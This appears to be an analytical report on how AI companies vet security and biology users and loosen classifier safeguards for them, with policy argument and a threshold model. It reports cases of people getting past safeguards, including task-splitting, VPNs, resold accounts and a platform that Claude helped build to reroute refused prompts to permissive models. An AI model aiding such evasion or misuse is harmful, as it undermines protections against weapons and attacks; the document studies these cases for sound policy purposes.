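The US government takes part in reviewing every Specialized application. Anthropic doesn't name the agency on its help page or explain whether the government can veto an applicant. A government may be better placed than an AI company to know who has authority to test the systems that move money between banks. Officials are also involved before anyone receives the most dangerous permissions, whereas in June the government intervened only after Fable 5 had gone on sale.

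### Proving that a red team is real

For the Red Team tier, the evidence depends on the type of applicant:

- A company's own red team has to show that the company runs a serious security programme. A current security certificate will do, as will a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The company names the team and its lead, gives an approximate headcount and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also supplies testers' certifications, public evidence of their work or a redacted test report.
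- An established testing firm needs one proof in its own name. This can be a testing accreditation, full membership of an international forum for incident response teams, the right to assign numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws, or a recent credit in that catalogue for reporting a flaw.
- A smaller testing firm without any of those proofs needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and at least two testers with offensive security certifications. It also has to provide a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months.
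- A government team supplies much the same evidence as a company's own team, but doesn't have to prove that its organisation has a security programme.

These requirements are uneven. A firm with one recent CVE credit doesn't need the certifications and client paperwork that a similar firm without one must supply, even though the credit shows only that the firm found and reported a flaw. Anthropic says that meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval, so its reviewers can ask for more evidence when a single proof seems weak.

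The evidence that a team's tests are authorised is also weaker than the evidence that the team exists. A company confirms that it will have permission for its tests, but it doesn't submit the permission for each one. Anthropic could hardly read every contract for thousands of tests, and even a genuine contract might not cover the server named in a particular request. Anthropic instead has to notice when a user's activity doesn't look like authorised work.

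### Keeping the access where it belongs

Many of Anthropic's requirements are meant to prevent theft. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to show which account it belongs to, and anyone who copies the key can use the account. If a customer replaces its keys every seven days, a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic bans long-lived keys in Defense Access and recommends that programs obtain temporary credentials from the customer's own identity service. Red Team and Specialized workspaces in the developer console already have to turn API keys off, although the general requirements for those tiers mention weekly replacement.

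Logins have a similar weakness. Multi-factor login adds a second proof, such as a code from a phone, but a fake login page can trick the user into entering both the password and the code. Phishing-resistant methods, such as a physical security key, prevent this because they work only with the genuine site. Anthropic requires them for the two higher tiers and, from 15 December, for Defense Access.

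The user limits are meant to curb the sharing of access. In the higher tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team named in its application. In the developer console, every administrator counts towards the limit. If the organisation goes over the limit, all its workspaces lose their special access until it removes someone, so administrators have a strong reason to keep the list short. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also have to prove that they administer the cloud account they want to link.

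Anthropic checks some of these settings automatically and leaves a workspace inactive until it meets the requirements. For other requirements, including background checks on staff, it accepts the organisation's statement that it has met them. An outsider can easily see that an API key has expired, but not how thoroughly an employer checked a new employee's background.

The programme normally requires data retention. An organisation with an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can take part without retention, but only for internal work. Such a customer could in principle have both looser cyber safeguards and much less monitoring, so the original vetting matters more. Anthropic also plans Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system in which eligible organisations will store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

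The Cyber Verification Program requires human review of automated safety flags by default. Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies use AI models, doesn't yet support this review, so for now Anthropic offers the program on Bedrock only to organisations with a retention exemption.

### Working for clients, and being turned down

Approval for a tier covers internal use, which means security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. It also covers people who hunt for bug bounties independently. A firm that serves customers needs another approval for each service or product, and Anthropic distinguishes between them by how close the customer gets to the model:

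- In a managed service, the firm's own staff use Claude, and the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed.
- In a constrained product, customers use a defensive tool built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these products only under Defense Access and with data retention on.
- In an unconstrained product, customers could prompt the model themselves. Anthropic isn't yet taking applications for these.

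The tester who needs an exploit for a client's server therefore has to work for a firm that has passed two reviews, one for Red Team Access and one for its managed service. If Anthropic meets its target times, the two reviews take about three weeks in total. The client can receive a report on the flaw but not access to the model. Without this rule, a vetted firm could resell its permissions to customers nobody had checked.

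Anthropic's help page doesn't list grounds for refusal, but its advice to rejected applicants suggests that common reasons include applying from the wrong account, choosing wrongly between business and individual verification, and supplying weak evidence. Applicants can reapply after seven days, and in the meantime they keep access to the public models and any lower tier they qualified for. This is sensible for honest applicants who filled in the form badly, though it also gives impostors another chance with better documents.

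The grounds for removal are more explicit. Serving customers through a product or service without approval violates the programme's terms, even if the work is harmless.

### OpenAI's path to Daybreak

OpenAI built up its vetting for cyber work in stages, introducing organisation verification in April 2025 and Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, the month it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It widened the Trusted Access programme in April 2026. Organisation verification helps establish who is behind an account, but for dual-use security work OpenAI also needs to know why the customer wants access.

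Security practitioners and companies now apply to OpenAI's Daybreak programme. According to *Request Daybreak Access*, members provide additional identification and information about their professional use, and can then use OpenAI's most capable models for dual-use security work. Applicants must complete the form accurately and answer any further questions before and after they get access. OpenAI also asks whether the applicant is a government body or directly supports one.

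OpenAI states these requirements in general terms, while Anthropic publishes the certificates and memberships it will accept. A detailed list helps honest firms prepare and predict the result, but it also shows impostors which documents to obtain. General requirements give OpenAI's reviewers more freedom to follow up on anything odd, but make their decisions harder for outsiders to assess. OpenAI doesn't expect the checks to prevent all misuse and also relies on its other cyber safeguards.

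### Vetting biologists

Anthropic vetted some biology users before it had a named programme for doing so. In 2025 it manually checked users who needed models without its weapons classifiers, looking at whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with Anthropic's policies and how well they protected information. Manual review works for a small number of exceptions, but it became less adequate in June 2026, when Fable 5's classifiers blocked nearly all of biology and thousands of ordinary researchers had a reason to want an exception.

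In September 2026 Anthropic announced its Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers adjusted safeguards to specialists. Arab48's *أنثروبيك" تنقل الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى "التجارب البيولوجيّة* (2026) reports that the programme covers drug discovery, biological research, clinical development and manufacturing. Early that month it was open by invitation only, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a software vendor's guide. The vaccine scientist's work would fit the programme's purpose, but at that stage good evidence would not have got her in without an invitation.

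Anthropic has also set up its own laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area for early-stage drug discovery, Arab48 adds. The company may have to vet its own competitors. It therefore has good reason to publish its biology criteria in as much detail as its cyber criteria, so that a rejected laboratory can see which requirement it failed to meet.

OpenAI runs two main programmes for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application for organisations that want to use OpenAI's mainline models. *Request access* covers GPT-Rosalind, its most capable model for life sciences research, which is available only as a limited preview.

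| | Trusted Access for Biology Research | GPT-Rosalind preview |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations | Organisations, with access for eligible institutions |
| Purpose | Research that fits the institution's mission and its approved application | Legitimate research with a clear public benefit |
| Identity and organisation | Verifiable identity, affiliation and authority to apply | Government ID check and basic business information |
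| Protection against insiders | Channels for reporting misconduct, regular access reviews, separation of duties, background checks where appropriate, a named person in charge | Misconduct reporting, controls on insider risk, a named person accountable for safety |
| Protection of the access | Notice to OpenAI within 24 hours of suspected misuse or unauthorised access | Access only for people with an approved need, prompt removal of access, protection against account theft |

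Both programmes give more attention to insiders than Anthropic's cyber programme does. An insider misuses access they legitimately hold, so checking their identity again would not reveal the misuse. Separation of duties helps because no privileged employee controls every step alone. For example, one person might grant access to the model while another reviews how colleagues use it.

For the mainline models, OpenAI backs these requirements with a contract. False information on the form counts as a serious breach, and the customer must report any important change in its circumstances. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. If a third party claims damages because someone used the access in violation of the terms, the customer generally has to pay. These rules give an institution a financial reason to supervise its researchers, but the 24-hour notice still depends on someone there spotting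 a problem.

The approved uses are broad and include developing vaccines, medicines, diagnostics and medical countermeasures, as well as clinical work, quality assurance and supervised teaching. The vaccine scientist is a clear match if her laboratory applies. A freelance biologist can't apply alone, whereas a freelance security researcher can apply to Anthropic's Defense tier. The rules differ because someone can test a software flaw on a laptop, but most biological research needs a laboratory, which can take responsibility for its staff.

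The Life Science Research Special Access Program is open only to select institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI. Applicants ask their account representative for a form.

Some access to GPT-Rosalind depends on the user working on biodefence or public health. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers to pay for access by trusted developers who are building defences against biological threats. One of the first is Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders for dangerous designs. OpenAI has also extended access to selected US government and allied partners with approved public health or biodefence missions. The sponsored programme is open to qualified applicants from any country, but OpenAI's examples are mostly institutions with a known public mission, which are the easiest to vet.

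### Chemists and Google's programme

None of the programmes described by Anthropic and OpenAI vets chemists separately. A chemist developing a nerve agent antidote would fit OpenAI's medical countermeasures category, but chemists outside medicine have no obvious route to being vetted.

A vetting programme for chemists would need partly different evidence, because a biosafety committee oversees work with organisms and may never see a project on industrial chemicals. The developer would have to find out who supervises the chemist's work, how the laboratory controls its materials and whether anyone tracks where they go.

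Google DeepMind also has a trusted access programme that vets users for advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Speaking to the newspaper, Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, described chemistry and biology together as very dual use. This suggests that Google, too, regards them as one problem.

### The "Know Your Scientist" proposal

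In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose relying much more on vetting for biological design tools, which are AI models that predict the structure of proteins or generate new ones. Researchers often reach these tools through a company's or institution's servers. The paper's title comes from "know your customer", the rule that banks must establish who their customers are.

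Feldman and colleagues argue that when developers can't tell whether an output is dangerous, they should ask whether they trust the person who requested it. They note that users can get around a filter that looks for forbidden words. A similarity search compares a generated sequence with those of known pathogens, so it misses a dangerous design that resembles none of them. Current tools also can't reliably predict from a sequence whether a protein will be toxic or make an organism more harmful.

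This argument is stronger for design tools than for chatbots. Someone who asks Claude how to grow a pathogen describes the task in words, which a classifier can compare with a written policy, but a string of letters representing a new protein includes no such description. Feldman and colleagues also point out that general chatbots have legitimate uses for much of the population, whereas few people outside research institutions need a tool that could design a dangerous pathogen. Chatbot companies can adopt parts of the proposal, but they can't require every user to have an institutional sponsor.

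The proposal has three tiers. Unlike Anthropic's access tiers, they aren't levels of permission, and all three apply to the same user:

1. Under institutional gatekeeping, a researcher applies through a university, company laboratory or similar body. The institution confirms the researcher's identity and role, vouches for the proposed use and accepts responsibility for the decision.
2. Under output screening, the developer compares generated sequences with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If the result looks dangerous and the declared research doesn't explain it, the developer can freeze the output until a person has reviewed it.
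3. Under behavioural monitoring, the developer looks for patterns over time, such as repeated suspicious outputs or use that doesn't match the declared project. A person has to review the evidence before the developer suspends anyone.

The user's declared purpose connects the tiers, because flagged work is checked against it. Suppose a researcher working on influenza vaccines generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. Screening flags them, but a reviewer sees that they fit the project and lets the work continue. If someone who claimed to be analysing mitochondrial genomes generates the same sequences, the mismatch leads to a closer investigation.

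Feldman and colleagues rely on institutions because these already oversee researchers through hiring, training, biosafety committees and ethics reviews. The developer decides which institutions to trust and can be stricter for riskier models. It might accept many institutions for a small protein model but very few for one that can design a whole genome. An independent researcher or a visiting scholar needs an institution to sponsor the application and supervise the work. If an institution repeatedly vouches for people who misuse the tools, all its researchers can lose access.

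Developers would automatically refuse people and organisations on official US lists of sanctioned parties, foreign terrorist organisations and entities subject to export restrictions, and anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. Feldman and colleagues also want developers to share a register of users who have lost access through misuse, so that someone banned by one platform can't move to another.

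They argue that companies could start immediately through their terms of service. Later, US research funders could make such checks a condition of grants, the National Institute of Standards and Technology could develop a common standard, and a federal agency could vet researchers who want the riskiest models. OpenAI's biology programmes already resemble the first tier in some ways, since they accept organisations and require a named person to oversee access. But OpenAI still checks each applicant itself instead of leaving the decision to the institution.

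### Where the comparison with banking fails

Banks combine an initial identity check with continuous monitoring, and Feldman and colleagues are right that each makes the other more useful. Monitoring can reveal odd behaviour, but a bank needs a verified name to know whose behaviour it is. Their proposal would have the research institution do the checking, and they compare it to a compliance officer. But a bank's compliance officer works for the bank, whereas the institution employs the customer being checked and may want the research to go ahead.

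The US Federal Select Agent Program, which Know Your Scientist also describes, is a closer precedent. It governs laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Federal law determines which agents the programme covers and who may not have access to them. The Justice Department conducts security risk assessments, while the laboratories register, appoint responsible officials and control access day by day. An institution in the programme answers to the government as well as to its own researchers. Under the voluntary version of Know Your Scientist, an institution's main penalty would be losing access to the tools.

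Mistakes are also harder for a developer to reverse than for a bank. A bank that becomes suspicious can sometimes stop a payment or trace the money. A developer can close an account, but it can't take back a protein design that the user has copied. Screening outputs before users receive them therefore matters more than the comparison with banking suggests, even though Feldman and colleagues present the weakness of screening as a reason to check users instead.

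They acknowledge several limits. Anyone can run a model whose weights are public on their own computers, without applying to an institution. A state with enough money could set up a front institution, although they note that banks have found ways to investigate customers who hide behind complicated ownership. Developers would also have to decide how much suspicious activity should trigger a review. Banks can learn from enormous numbers of transactions and past cases of fraud, but there are few confirmed attempts to build biological weapons from which to set a threshold.

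An insider is harder still to screen out, because the affiliation is genuine. In September 2026 Anthropic reported identifying about 35 research efforts with potentially concerning biological activity in 30 days of use. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, the people in its five detailed case studies were working scientists, and the company couldn't be certain whether they intended harm. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes one case, in which a user affiliated with a military research institute asked for help with a grant application for a project to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. After Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

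A check of this user's affiliation might well have found nothing wrong, and the institute might have vouched for the project. The VPNs would have looked suspicious, but the research would have matched the declared purpose exactly. Banks mostly look for customers whose transactions don't fit their stated business. In a case like this one, the declared research is itself dangerous, so the developer has to decide which research it is willing to assist, even when everyone involved has told the truth.

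## How vetting changes what the classifiers allow

For an approval to have any effect, the developer must change how its safeguards treat the applicant's account. It can do this in four ways, each of which leaves a different amount of protection in place.

### Four ways an access tier can work

| Change for approved users | Effect | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Switch a classifier off | Nothing in that hazard domain triggers a block | No block remains, even for ransomware or a weapon |
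| Raise its threshold | The system acts only on higher scores | Recall falls for everything in scope, including the worst requests |
| Remove some categories from its scope | Dual-use requests go through, and prohibited ones still trigger a block | The classifier has to make finer distinctions |
| Open a more capable model | The user gets stronger answers | A malicious user gets stronger answers too |

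The change that developers have documented best is the removal of some blocked categories. Under the July 2026 rules in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, approval lifted the blocks on dual-use work such as exploiting a vulnerability, but ransomware stayed blocked even for approved users. Anthropic emailed a customer the same terms that September in *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), saying that it would no longer block basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work by default, and that the change applied to only one organisation's account. OpenAI does something similar in biology, where it still blocks weaponization requests from the institutions it approves.

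Anthropic has also switched classifiers off, for the few biology users it checked by hand in 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve some models for vetted users. OpenAI doesn't explain on its Daybreak application page whether its cyber safeguards change for the members who get its most capable models. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as the public Fable 5.1, so its extra capability comes from looser safeguards.

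Neither company describes raising a threshold for a vetted group. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* comes closest, saying that the company is refining its safeguards partly by "factoring in a range of account trust signals". Anthropic doesn't list the signals or explain what they affect. If they affect thresholds, two people who had never applied for vetting could send the same request and get different results. In October Anthropic also advertised "reduced blocking classifiers" for approved users, which could mean fewer classifiers, narrower scopes or higher thresholds.

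Removing categories for vetted users can help where raising the threshold would not. A classifier trained on a written policy scores how well a request fits a category, and a penetration tester's request for an exploit fits as well as an intruder's. Both might score 0.99, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 would not help the tester. It would help someone whose requests score between those thresholds, such as an analyst whose log files contain traces of an attack.

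However, removing a category makes classification harder. A classifier that blocks all offensive work only has to recognise it, while one that permits exploits but prohibits ransomware has to tell the two apart within the same project. This may be partly why Anthropic warns approved users to expect some mistaken blocks.

Each programme also changes the safeguards only in its own domain. For example, Anthropic adjusts only its cyber safeguards for members of the Cyber Verification Program. A security tester examining a gene-sequencing laboratory's software could therefore have every cyber permission and still trigger the biology classifier.

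### What moved between July and October 2026

In July Anthropic published the list of cyber activities it prohibited on Fable 5. In October, when it introduced its three tiers, it published one shorter list of activities it prohibits in every tier.

| Activity | Fable 5, July | Verification programme, from October |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, data-wiping programs, denial of service, sabotage of physical systems | Prohibited | Prohibited in every tier, under extortion, mass destruction, denial of service and physical-world damage |
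| Evading security software, hidden control channels, developing malware | Prohibited | Not on the list for every tier; Red Team Access covers imitating attackers and building offensive tools |
| Moving stolen data out of a network, attacks on the internet's routing system | Prohibited | Not on the list, and not among any tier's permitted work |
| Penetration testing, exploit development | High-risk, blocked | Permitted under Red Team Access |
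| Testing industrial control and interbank systems | High-risk, blocked | Permitted under Specialized Access |
| Taking malware apart to understand it | Benign, allowed | Permitted under Defense Access; classifiers may interrupt other users |
| Election interference, any request with stated malicious intent | Not on the cyber list | Prohibited in every tier |

The July list consists largely of techniques, while the October list consists of harmful results and purposes. A team that imitates a real intruder normally has to get past security software and control the machines it has entered, so Red Team Access would be of limited use if every technique on the July list were still prohibited. Some of these techniques are probably now permitted after vetting. Anthropic doesn't confirm this for each technique, and it presents the October list as examples, so an activity missing from that list may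 still be prohibited.

The table also compares a public model with a programme for vetted users. The change looks smaller when only approved users are compared. In July, they could not get help with ransomware or mass data theft. The October list still prohibits ransomware, as a form of extortion, but does not include data theft.

Anthropic publishes no separate list of what each tier forbids, so users have to infer the limits of their tier from what the next one permits. Defense Access covers checking that a reported flaw is real, while Red Team Access covers developing exploits. The boundary between them is unclear because people usually prove a flaw is real by writing a small exploit for it.

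### When vetting should change the decision

The formula for the safety margin can also show when vetting should open a request. In its earlier use, p was the probability that a request belonged to a prohibited category. Here, p is the probability that the person asking is malicious, B is the cost of blocking a legitimate user, and H is the harm of helping a malicious one. The rule has the same form as before, so the developer should block when:

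p > B / (B + H)

Vetting lowers p. Suppose that among people who send a certain kind of request, 1 in 50 unvetted askers is malicious, compared with 1 in 5,000 vetted ones. The request also contains wording that is three times likelier to come from a malicious asker, which multiplies the odds by three. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Unvetted asker | Vetted asker |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of malice before reading the request | 1 to 49 | 1 to 4,999 |
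| Odds after reading it | 3 to 49 | 3 to 4,999 |
| Probability of malice | About 5.8% | About 0.06% |
| Decision if H is 100 × B (threshold about 1%) | Block | Allow |
| Decision if H is 100,000 × B (threshold about 0.001%) | Block | Block |

If H is 100 times B, as it might be for a tester who needs an exploit for one client's server, the developer should help a vetted user but block an unvetted one. If H is 100,000 times B, as it might be for help in making a pathogen spread more easily, the developer should block even the vetted user. With these rates, vetting changes the decision only when H is between about 16 and 1,700 times B. The developer should help everyone below that range and no one above it.

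For the classifiers to allow the most dangerous request, vetting would have to reduce the share of malicious people among those making it to less than 1 in 300,000. A developer could hardly show that vetting had achieved this, because at that rate it would need hundreds of thousands of vetted users to expect even one malicious person among them.

The classifier still matters for vetted users when H is 100 times B, because wording that malicious askers are more than 50 times as likely to use as legitimate askers would push a vetted user over the 1% threshold.

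Getting from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5,000, as in the example, requires very selective vetting. If malicious and honest people are equally likely to apply, and the developer approves 90% of the honest applicants, it can approve only about 0.9% of the malicious ones. Some malicious people will never apply, which makes the task easier. Anthropic's and OpenAI's application pages don't give approval rates or estimates of vetting mistakes, so outsiders can't tell how far vetting lowers p.

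Vetting can also change B and H. A professional loses more from a block than a curious member of the public does, which raises B and favours allowing the request. But a biologist with a laboratory can act on dangerous advice that would be useless to most people, which raises H. Vetting in biology selects people with the skill and equipment to do the work, so a malicious person who gets through may be unusually dangerous.

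### The argument for tying permission to vetting

The case for giving vetted users more permission rests on four premises:

1. The text of a request often can't show what the sender intends.
2. Vetting helps to predict intent.
3. Approved access stays with the people the developer approved.
4. People without approval can still do necessary work.

Giving vetted users looser classifier settings assumes that text alone doesn't reveal intent, since otherwise the developer could rely on classifiers without vetting anyone. It also assumes that vetting predicts intent and that access doesn't leak. If either assumption were wrong, the looser settings would help attackers as much as defenders. Finally, it assumes that people without approval can still do necessary work, because otherwise some of the safety would come from preventing that work. There are serious objections to each of these assumptions,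 and others to the arrangement as a whole.

### The scientists whom Anthropic cut off

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides the best public evidence on whether text can show intent. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. None of the cases involved the Fable or Mythos models.

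| Research | How the scientists reached Claude | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | A platform that served dozens of life scientists | The biology classifier blocked the requests for help with a grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | One researcher, through US servers, over several weeks | The classifiers confined the work to two weaker models |
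| Genes that help orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | A resold account with more than a dozen unrelated customers | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Molecules based on animal venoms, for painkillers and other medicines | A researcher in a state-supported programme | The work went ahead largely unimpeded |
| Redesigned toxins, for a national research programme | A researcher who told Claude to keep the agents' identities vague in progress reports | The work went ahead largely unimpeded |

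Anthropic banned the accounts but never established that anyone was building a weapon. Volz interviewed Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, for the New York Times report *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Klein found it concerning that a military institution was doing this kind of work on chikungunya, but added, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised."

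Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries. According to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams, the company suspected in every case that the researchers had ties to a government or military in a banned country, had deliberately hidden their identity and location, or both. Such concealment is suspicious, but a scientist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude has to hide their location to use it at all. In the venom and toxin cases, Anthropic said it banned the researchers for breaking these regional rules.

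Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the findings before publication, went further than Anthropic. He described them to Volz as "chilling examples" of weapons developers with state backing using AI. He may have good reasons for that view, but the published evidence doesn't establish it. The figure of about 35 research efforts, which news coverage repeated, came from a search of 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, but Anthropic classed most of those efforts as ordinary civilian science.

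The bans did not stop the research from advancing either. The operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days, and Claude helped edit texts that now emphasised how the changes weakened the virus.

The premise about text holds up well in biology, even against the objection that a long record reveals more than a single request. Anthropic itself says that exchanges that look harmless one at a time can give clear warning when staff read them together and in context. But in these cases the staff had long records and much of the context, and they still could not determine what the scientists intended.

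It is weaker in cyber, where attackers sometimes reveal themselves. In the same report, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator who was building spyware, but the safeguards did less well when he split the work into small, ordinary-looking tasks.

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its strongest biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The five cases aren't enough to support that conclusion. They are evidence that a classifier can't judge intent, but they don't show whether vetting can, because the report doesn't describe any of the scientists as having been vetted.

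### Insiders

The strongest objection to treating vetting as a predictor of intent is that insiders have genuine credentials. The chikungunya researchers were real virologists, and the bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context.

Vetting may fail even when a user's intent is honest, because the user may not know what the work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive research because their superiors had not told them the programme's purpose, so a vetting interview would have found them sincere.

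In cyber, a criminal can have a good record. An attacker suspected of links to the ShinyHunters extortion group claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies he had also broken into and extorted. Applicants to the Cyber Verification Program can submit links to their bug bounty profiles as evidence, and his would have looked genuine.

The best reply is that vetting only has to lower the share of malicious users, and that a developer can consider the organisation as well as the individual. In October, Anthropic listed factors that may count against an organisation, including its legal environment, the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access to them, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These factors would have counted against a military virology institute even if every scientist there was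 sincere, but they would also count against a military hospital that develops vaccines.

Vetting therefore predicts the average risk of a group of users, which is a weaker claim than the premise. That is enough for requests where H is moderate. For the worst requests, the formula blocks everyone, including the insider, so it doesn't rely on vetting.

### Stolen and shared accounts

People the developer never approved can also gain an approved user's access. In the ShinyHunters cases, attackers stole AI companies' API keys from their victims' suppliers. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A vetted account would be more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one because its safeguards are looser.

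Even rare account theft could outweigh careful vetting. If thieves controlled one vetted account in 1,000, the share of malicious users among vetted accounts in the example would rise from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 830, and five out of six of those malicious users would be thieves. The example request would still get through, because the probability of malice would rise only to about 0.36%. But preventing theft would improve safety more than examining applicants more closely.

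Account sharing is harder to detect when the account holder cooperates. The orthopoxvirus application came from an account whose customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

The reply is that technical controls like those in Anthropic's programme limit the damage. Weekly key replacement, for example, would have cut off the three-week attack's access within a week. These controls are weakest in the lowest tier. On Team plans, Anthropic gives Defense Access to every user in the organisation, and the administrator can't restrict it to security staff. The premise is therefore reasonable for a small red team but doubtful for a whole company.

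### Independent and foreign researchers

Unvetted users can still review and patch code, and Anthropic also lets them plan for likely threats and sort security alerts. Their dual-use biology requests usually go to a weaker model.

The objection is that some necessary work remains closed to people who could do it well. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes running into Anthropic's new restrictions during offensive security work in April, when only organisations Anthropic had picked could use Mythos. Anthropic has since opened applications, but an individual can get only Defense Access, so an independent researcher who develops exploits for a living has to join an organisation to get more. Anthropic also expects to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, and in July it offered them an appeal form.

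Independent biologists have even fewer options. Under the Know Your Scientist proposal, an institution could sponsor them. Feldman and colleagues add that a refusal to sponsor someone is itself a signal of risk. This seems unfair to outsiders, because an institution might refuse only to avoid liability for a stranger.

Foreign researchers' access depends on politics as well as on their own records. In June, the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. One critic said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* that such a blunt restriction could slow patching, split security teams and push people towards less transparent channels. The September cases fit the last part of that warning, because some of the scientists reached Claude through resellers, which made it harder for Anthropic to know who they were. A virologist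 tracking bird flu in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer its service can't apply for vetting, even though her work might protect people everywhere.

Supporters can reply that the weaker models are still useful and that outsiders can gain access through sponsorship, but these points only partly answer the objection. This premise is the weakest of the four, and a developer should treat the work that the arrangement prevents as a real drawback.

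### Privacy and data retention

Anthropic normally requires approved security users to accept data retention and human review, which is more monitoring than other users face. This creates a privacy risk, because a penetration tester's conversations can describe a client's unfixed security flaws and how to exploit them. Anyone who stole those records could use them to attack the client.

Without stored conversations, however, a developer can't investigate. The chikungunya platform sent its traffic through a service with zero data retention to hide the content. A developer that let every approved user opt out of retention would be relying entirely on its initial check. Anthropic's plan to let some organisations store the data themselves is a sensible compromise, as long as its investigators can read the records when they need to and a dishonest customer can't delete them first.

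### Who decides what counts as legitimate

The same company makes the rules, judges the applicants and sells the product. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A developer could be too generous to a large customer or too harsh on a competitor, and an applicant would find it hard to prove either.

A government could decide instead, but the events of June 2026 are discouraging. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the Trump administration to reverse its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, argued that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research. Officials may know more than a company about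 spies and front organisations, but they can act for political reasons, and a government's mistake affects every user at once.

Weber wants developers to limit these biological capabilities to trusted researchers, which leaves open who decides whom to trust. A fairer arrangement would have the developer publish its criteria and explain its refusals, and have someone not involved in the original decision hear appeals. Anthropic's list of factors is a start, but an applicant who learns only that "the nature of the work" may count against them can't do much with that.

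### Models without such controls

Vetting burdens honest users without protecting anyone if attackers can switch to an open-weight model, which they can run on their own computers without being vetted.

Some of the people in the September report did use other models. The developer of the chikungunya platform sent more permissive models the prompts that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code that redirected the prompts, because he presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. A researcher in China who was building software to plan attacks on air defences used both Claude and a model that ran on an internal network.

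But a less capable substitute is less useful. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic estimates that the models provided mainly clerical help. People also went to considerable trouble to keep using Claude, which suggests they thought the alternatives were worse.

The formula accounts for this if H includes only the harm the model adds to what an attacker could do without it. As open-weight models improve, H falls and the threshold rises. If H fell from 100 to 10 times B in the example, the threshold would be about 9%, and the developer should help even the unvetted asker, whose probability of malice is 5.8%. Vetting for a given task is therefore worthwhile only while the developer's model is clearly ahead of open-weight models. For the most dangerous biological work, H is so large that even a small lead may be enough to justify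 vetting.

### Why monitoring continues after approval

Vetting establishes facts about an applicant on the day of the application, but afterwards an employee can change jobs, a company can change owners, and a thief can copy an access key. Vetting can also miss malicious applicants. If a developer approves 10,000 people and 1 in 5,000 of them is malicious, two malicious people have special access, and only their later behaviour can reveal them.

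Monitoring applies the vetting example's reasoning over a longer period. If a vetted user sends one request with wording that a malicious asker is three times as likely to use, the probability that the user is malicious rises only to 0.06%. If each of four requests added independent evidence of that strength, the odds would rise to 81 to 4,999, a probability of about 1.6%. That is above the 1% threshold, which no single request would have crossed alone.

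Requests from the same person are rarely independent. A red team hired to imitate a ransomware gang will use alarming language all week for one innocent reason. The developer therefore learns more from requests that don't match the approved work than from the number of alarming requests. If a firm said it would test a bank's website and its account starts scanning hospitals in another country, the change matters even if each scan is routine.

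Feldman and colleagues explain that the developer has to do this monitoring itself because it runs the model and so sees all of the researchers' use. Their institution knows them but sees little of what they do with the model. Anthropic says it retains data in the cyber programme to detect bad actors.

Verified identity also makes a ban more effective. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned quickly because he could register consumer subscriptions under new identities. A vetted firm that lost its access would need a new business registration, new credentials and another successful application to regain the same permissions.
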